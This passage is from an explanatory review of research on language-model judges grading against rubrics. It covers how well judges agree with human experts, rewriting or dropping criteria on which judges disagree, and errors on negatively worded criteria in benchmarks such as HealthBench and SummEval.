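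Those overall figures are still higher than any judge's agreement with the experts, which ranged from 0.10 to 0.25. An earlier design choice may have contributed to the gap. The model that graded plans during training was too lenient at first, so Goel and colleagues told it to list a plan's weaknesses before grading the items. This made it stricter and brought its grades closer to Claude 4 Sonnet's. But Claude agreed with the experts at a kappa of only 0.13 to 0.16, so grading more like Claude did not ensure closer agreement with the experts.

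The judges' pass rates are badly misleading as a measure of how many requirements a plan meets, but the difference in threshold mattered much less for comparing the two models. Training raised the share of satisfied items by 6.0 points according to the experts and by about 5.8 points according to the average of the three judges, who graded a larger set of goals.

A strict rule may also be better for training. Goel and colleagues trained one version of a smaller model with a reward that checked only whether a plan addressed each item, and another version with all seven guidelines. Model judges preferred the second version's plans in 69% of comparisons, but they rated the first version's plans as more feasible. No experts took part in that comparison. Experts did compare the larger model's plans from before and after training with the strict rule, and they preferred the later ones 70% of the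 time.

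## Rewriting the criteria on which judges disagree

The examples and context that helped GPT-4o grade essays came from human graders. A developer without human grades can still look for unclear criteria by checking where several judges disagree. In a preregistered study, Han and Kim tested whether rewriting these criteria makes the judges agree with each other more often, and whether it also brings their verdicts closer to people's.

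### Finding the contested clauses

The procedure starts with a written guideline for one quality, such as the coherence of a news summary.

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the guideline into clauses with one requirement each. HealthBench's 34 shared criteria stay whole and count as one clause each.
2. Five judges grade a fifth of the answers. They record "pass", "fail" or "not applicable" for every clause and give a short reason.
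3. A program calculates how often two judges gave different verdicts on each clause.
4. The program selects the clauses with the highest rates, up to five per guideline and never more than half of its clauses.
5. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, using the answers that divided the judges and the judges' reasons. If all five judges passed some answers and failed others, the new clause also gets up to two pairs of examples.

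Human grades play no part in any of these steps.

Five judges form 10 pairs, so a three-to-two split counts as 6 disagreements out of 10. The calculation leaves out every pair in which a judge answered "not applicable". Suppose two judges answer "not applicable" and three answer "fail" when they apply the dose criterion to the headache answer. The only pairs left are those among the three who answered "fail", so the disagreement rate is zero. The procedure therefore does not count disputes about whether a criterion applies, even though the judges' answers record them.

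Longer text or added examples might raise agreement in any clause. To control for this, Han and Kim had the editor rewrite an equal number of clauses drawn at random from those the program had not selected, with the same prompt and the same rule for examples. Each version changes 23 clauses across three datasets. Sixteen of the control clauses received examples, compared with only 12 of the contested ones, so the examples can't explain an advantage for the contested clauses. The control is imperfect because the editor sees fewer disputed answers for a clause that causes little disagreement and may change it less.

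| Dataset | Material | Human grades |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 400 news summaries, rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities | Average of three experts |
| HealthBench | 1,000 medical answers, each with one criterion | Majority of physicians |
| USR Topical-Chat | 360 chatbot replies, rated on six qualities | Average of three annotators |

The five judges (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) graded the remaining four fifths of the material with the original guidelines and with each edited version. Han and Kim had specified nine comparisons beforehand in their own version-controlled protocol. They counted a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

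### More agreement on one dataset out of three

The table shows the nine differences, with 95% intervals in brackets. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and a rank correlation for USR.

| Dataset | Alpha, contested clauses edited vs original | Alpha, contested vs control clauses edited | Agreement with people, contested clauses edited vs original |
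|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646 when the editor rewrote the contested clauses but stayed nearly unchanged, at 0.572, when it rewrote the control clauses, so the choice of clauses mattered. The editor and three of the judges are Claude models, so the editor might favor wording that those judges interpret the same way. But agreement also rose among Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, small models from three different companies (weighted kappa from 0.578 to 0.654).

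The judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change, but it may have risen or fallen slightly. The interval includes both a rise in tau of 0.021 and a fall of 0.037. If no ratings were tied, that rise would mean that judges and experts put about one more pair of summaries in every 100 in the same order, and that fall would mean about two fewer. The interval is evidence against a gain as large as GPT-4o's 0.102 on word choice in the essay study.

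Han and Kim did not run the test needed to support a claim of no change, which requires choosing a negligible difference in advance and showing that the interval lies within it. The SummEval interval would lie within a margin of 0.05 but not one of 0.02. The interval is also rough because the 320 test summaries come from only 20 articles.

The comparison with the original guideline also combines two changes, the list format and the rewriting. Turning the guideline into a list of clauses lowered tau from 0.501 to 0.480 before any rewriting. Tau was then 0.494 with the contested clauses rewritten and 0.516 with the control clauses rewritten. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the edits may have brought judges slightly closer to the experts only by making up for a loss caused by the list. Rewriting the contested clauses still improved agreement with people less than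 rewriting the control clauses did. The order was the same on all three datasets, though no interval excluded zero.

On HealthBench, the editor changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, which cover 120 of the 799 test cases, or 15%. If alpha stayed the same on the other cases, it would have had to rise by about 0.33 on those 120 to raise overall alpha by 0.05. The lack of an overall effect is therefore weak evidence of whether the edits worked where they applied. None of the five criteria received examples, so the test covers only rewording.

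The lower macro F1 on HealthBench is weak evidence of harm, because its p-value is 0.155 after correction for nine tests. The human comparison also leaves out the roughly 18% of cases without a physician majority, which is a large omission on a benchmark where physicians often disagree. On USR, alpha rose by less than the required 0.05, and judges already agreed closely on several of the six qualities.

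### The editor has to choose a reading

An editor that sees only the judges' verdicts and reasons can detect that a clause has two readings, but it can't tell which one the experts used. Han and Kim suggest that this is why the judges agreed more with each other but not with people.

The criterion "The answer names two risks of surgery and anaesthesia" could mean two risks in total or two of each. Suppose three judges read it the first way and two read it the second way, and the readings give different verdicts on 40 of 100 answers. The editor adopts the majority's reading and changes the wording to "two risks in total, of either kind". All five judges then grade every answer the same way.

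| Experts' reading | Version | Pairs of judges that agree | Average judge matches experts | Panel majority matches experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two in total | Original | 76% | 84% | 100% |
| Two in total | Rewritten | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two of each | Original | 76% | 76% | 60% |
| Two of each | Rewritten | 100% | 60% | 60% |

The average judge's agreement with experts rises by 16 points if the editor picks the experts' reading and falls by 16 if it doesn't. Over many clauses, an editor that is right half the time would make judges agree more with each other without changing their average agreement with experts. The panel's majority verdict stays the same either way, because most judges already held the reading the editor chose. Han and Kim used the majority verdict for HealthBench and the average of the five ratings for the other datasets, so their comparison with people would miss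 some changes in individual judges.

The attached examples have the same limitation. They come from answers on which all five judges agreed, so they illustrate the judges' common reading.

Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, then settling their meaning with a few human labels or the original instructions to annotators. A few labels can be enough if people grade only answers on which the readings differ. If an expert applies the intended reading correctly 80% of the time, there is about a 94% chance that most of the verdicts on five such answers will match that reading. Asking whoever wrote the criterion takes even less work. Neither approach works if the experts hold different readings, as the Thai bar examiners did.

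### What judges share only with each other

Judges can also come to agree on something people don't share for reasons other than choosing the wrong reading. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five judges with three independent human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. They calculated correlations between pairs of individual raters. Comparing a judge with the average of the three people would have given it an easier target, since averaging removes some of the noise in people's ratings.

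| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Whether the answer contains invented content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Whether the answer fulfils checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two questions, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but agreement between judges and people was only 58% and 66% as high as agreement between people. On checkable requirements, it was 88% as high. Goel and colleagues found a similar difference with research plans, where judges matched experts' preferences in 78% to 84% of comparisons about meeting the requirements and 50% to 66% of comparisons about clear execution.

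A simple model shows how judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. Suppose a judge's rating is the sum of three unrelated parts: the quality that people respond to, a preference that only judges share (for fluent prose, say), and random variation particular to that judge. In this example, rewriting the criterion turns half of the random variation into shared preference.

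| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the quality people respond to | 1 | 1 |
| Variance from the judges' shared preference | 1 | 2 |
| Variance from each judge's own scatter | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation between two judges | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between one judge and people | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation between the average of five judges and people | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Individual judges' scores are no closer to people's scores than before, and the panel's average is further away. Averaging reduces the random differences between judges but doesn't remove a preference they all share.

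Mukherjee and colleagues found this limit in their data. They compared judges with the average of two people, using a third person as the benchmark. On checkable requirements, the average of five judges correlated at 0.63 with the two people, against 0.55 for the third person. On language, the five judges reached 0.38, against 0.43 for the third person, and extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges gives only about 0.40. On invented content, the extrapolated figure is 0.43, against 0.44 for the third person, a difference too small to mean much.

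These results don't show why judges and people differ, and only one of the three questions was checkable. The gap between judges' agreement with each other and their agreement with people ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. The results are still a reason not to treat a larger panel as a replacement for human grades, particularly on evaluative criteria.

Mukherjee and colleagues also trained three open models on human ratings from a second dataset, of health advice, but this didn't remove the gap. After training, the models used more of the rating scale, but their rankings of the answers were only slightly closer to people's. The best result came from a trained model that was also given human-rated examples while grading. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.184, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5, and both are low.

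### A correct explanation with the wrong verdict

Before their main experiment, Han and Kim gave every judge pairs of answers, one clearly good and one clearly bad. Two judges failed to tell the answers apart under C31, the HealthBench criterion that an answer fails if it asks the user for more information. The criterion's first step covers follow-up questions, and its second covers statements of what information would help. The judge is instructed to set "criteria_met" to true if the answer passes both steps and to false if it fails either.

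In the test, a user asks where to collect a printed visit summary and mentions that the clinic's directory lists the place as Desk Azure. The good answer names Desk Azure. The bad one asks which desk the directory lists. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the criterion as met for both. Its explanation for the bad answer correctly says that the answer asks follow-up questions and fails the first step, but concludes that the criterion is met, "meaning it fails the rubric requirement". GPT-6 Luna also passed both answers, without an explanation.

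This looks more like an error than what Han and Kim describe, which is ambiguity in how a negated criterion translates into an output value. C31 specifies which value to record, and no single reading of "met" fits both of Haiku's verdicts. The bad answer should get false if "met" means that the answer passes, and the good answer should get false if it means that the fault is present.

The wording makes the error easier to make. In HealthBench's negative criteria, "met" means that the answer has the fault. C31 also describes a fault, but there "met" means that the answer avoids it. The task may have been harder still for Luna because Han and Kim's score-only form has no "criteria_met" field. They standardized the output instruction and let Luna reason slightly more on the same day, so it is unclear which change helped it succeed in the checks afterward.

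The order of the verdict and the explanation may matter too. Han and Kim write that Haiku's explanation of the failure came before its verdict, but the output they print has the verdict first. Software may have rearranged the fields. If not, Haiku produced "true" before working through the steps, and asking for the explanation first might have prevented the mistake.

C31 was not among the five criteria the editor later rewrote. Pairs of opposite answers reveal this kind of error more directly than disagreement among judges does, since any consistent reading of a criterion should give the two answers different verdicts. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* on Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model. When they reversed the answer but kept the criterion, the verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

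### Instructions for negative criteria

A judge prompt can state what "met" means when a criterion describes a fault. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this at length for 12,337 criteria on Chinese legal questions. In its prompt, "true" means that the answer matches the criterion's description, whether the description is of a merit or a fault. If the criterion is "provides clearly wrong or misleading legal information" and the answer is correct, the judge should record false. The prompt also tells the judge whether the current criterion is negative.

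This instruction could cause the mistake that Haiku made if it were applied to C31. A judge that mistook C31 for a negative criterion would look for follow-up questions, find them in the bad answer and record true. The label in the prompt would prevent this only if it identified C31 as a positive criterion. A better solution is to reword C31 as "The answer does not ask the user for more information", with positive points, or "The answer asks the user for more information", with negative points.

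The judge in *LEXRUBRIC* agreed with three legal experts on 79.4% of verdicts on average, with a kappa of 0.589. *LEXRUBRIC* gives no separate figure for negative criteria and no comparison with a shorter prompt, so the effect of the instruction is unknown.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses separate prompts for merits and pitfalls. For a pitfall, the judge reports only whether it is PRESENT or NOT_PRESENT, and a program then converts NOT_PRESENT into credit, so the judge never has to decide whether "met" is good or bad. Pitfalls that describe an omission remain awkward, because the judge must answer PRESENT when something is missing.

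In *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on a cancer of the upper throat, an omission criterion such as "fails to mention" is true only if the required information is absent. For other faults, the judge has to identify the offending content before marking the criterion true. These rules should reduce penalties for faults that an answer doesn't contain, but they don't specify whether a partial mention counts as an omission.

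Another model can also check whether a judge's explanation supports its verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a prompt for this. Under that prompt, a verdict of "true" is consistent only if the explanation supports every required part of the criterion. Haiku's verdict on the bad answer would fail this check. Luna gave no explanation, so its verdict couldn't be checked this way.

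Checking the judge will not help if a criterion's points have the wrong sign. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench criterion that subtracted 8 points from answers that told users what to do when emergency services arrive, including following the dispatcher's instructions. Even if judges agreed perfectly that an answer gives this advice, their verdicts would lower the score of a good answer. The physicians kept the requirement and changed its points from −8 to +8.

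The reviewers also found criteria that were opposites of each other. One gave 10 points for advising immediate care if leg cramps came with signs of a blood clot, and another took away 10 points for failing to give that advice. An answer without the advice therefore scored 20 points lower than one with it. The reviewers deleted the negative version. Before deleting it, a developer could use the pair to test the judge, because a judge that marks both criteria as met has made at least one error.

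### Dropping criteria instead of rewriting them

If rewriting risks choosing the wrong reading, a developer may prefer to remove the criteria on which judges disagree. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, calculate a score for each criterion:

score = (1 + answers on which all judges agree) / (2 + all answers)

A criterion is kept if its score reaches a threshold, which is 0.80 at the strictest setting. The score is the number of answers on which the judges agree unanimously plus 1, divided by the total number of answers plus 2. If they agree unanimously on 9 of 10 answers, the score is 10/12, or 0.83, and the criterion is kept. With 8 of 10, the score is 0.75 and the criterion is dropped. Adding 1 and 2 keeps a small sample from counting for too much, so unanimous agreement on two answers out of two also gives only 0.75.

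This is less strict than requiring unanimity on every answer, which would remove many clear criteria because of occasional errors. If three judges each make an independent error on 4.5% of answers, all three agree on about 87% of them. The chance that they agree on every answer is only about 25% for 10 answers and 6% for 20. The score for such a criterion would tend toward 0.87, which is above the threshold. With five judges it would tend toward 0.79, so a developer who enlarges the panel without lowering the threshold would start to lose clear criteria.

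On JudgmentBench, a set of 30 legal tasks with 457 criteria and human labels, filtering raised the judges' kappa with the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. The filter didn't use those labels, so this is better evidence than a rise in agreement among the judges alone. But kappa rose because it was computed on fewer criteria, not because any judge changed a verdict. For example, if judges match experts on 95% of verdicts for eight easy criteria and 65% for two hard ones, dropping the hard ones raises the average from 89% to 95% without improving any verdict.

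The paper doesn't report how many legal criteria remained. On two sets of financial tasks, the same threshold removed more than half of the criteria, keeping 286 of 624 and 81 of 195. Agreement rose on these tasks too, but it was measured against reference labels from a model. On the legal tasks, a criterion's score correlated only weakly (0.127) with how well judges matched people. Between 55.6% and 62.9% of the judges' labels were positive, compared with 47.1% of people's, and Chen, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that filtering does not fully remove this mismatch.

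When a filter removes criteria on which judges disagree, the loss to the developer depends on why they disagreed. Suppose a criterion for a legal letter is "The letter does not concede a point that the client could win". Applying it takes judgment, so judges may often disagree, and the filter would remove it. A letter that concedes the client's best argument could then get full marks. In one collection of answers on high-risk tasks, the stricter filter, which requires unanimity, left no criteria.

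The filter can also keep a criterion that judges can't apply. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs in 5 of 100 answers, and the judges agree that the other 95 don't have it but split on all five that do. The score is 96/102, or 0.94, so the filter keeps the criterion. Correcting agreement for chance would reveal this disagreement. The filter also keeps criteria that all the judges misread in the same way, and only human verdicts would reveal those.

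A developer can remove disputed answers instead of disputed criteria. In four training runs with two judges, Liu and colleagues excluded 25.35% of 25,600 answers because the judges' ratings differed too much. This keeps every criterion in use but discards answers that one judge graded correctly, such as the one about the child's refusal to donate bone marrow. That criterion was clear, so rewriting or dropping it would have been a mistake. A person who read the disputed answer could have kept the correct verdict and identified the judge that needed fixing.
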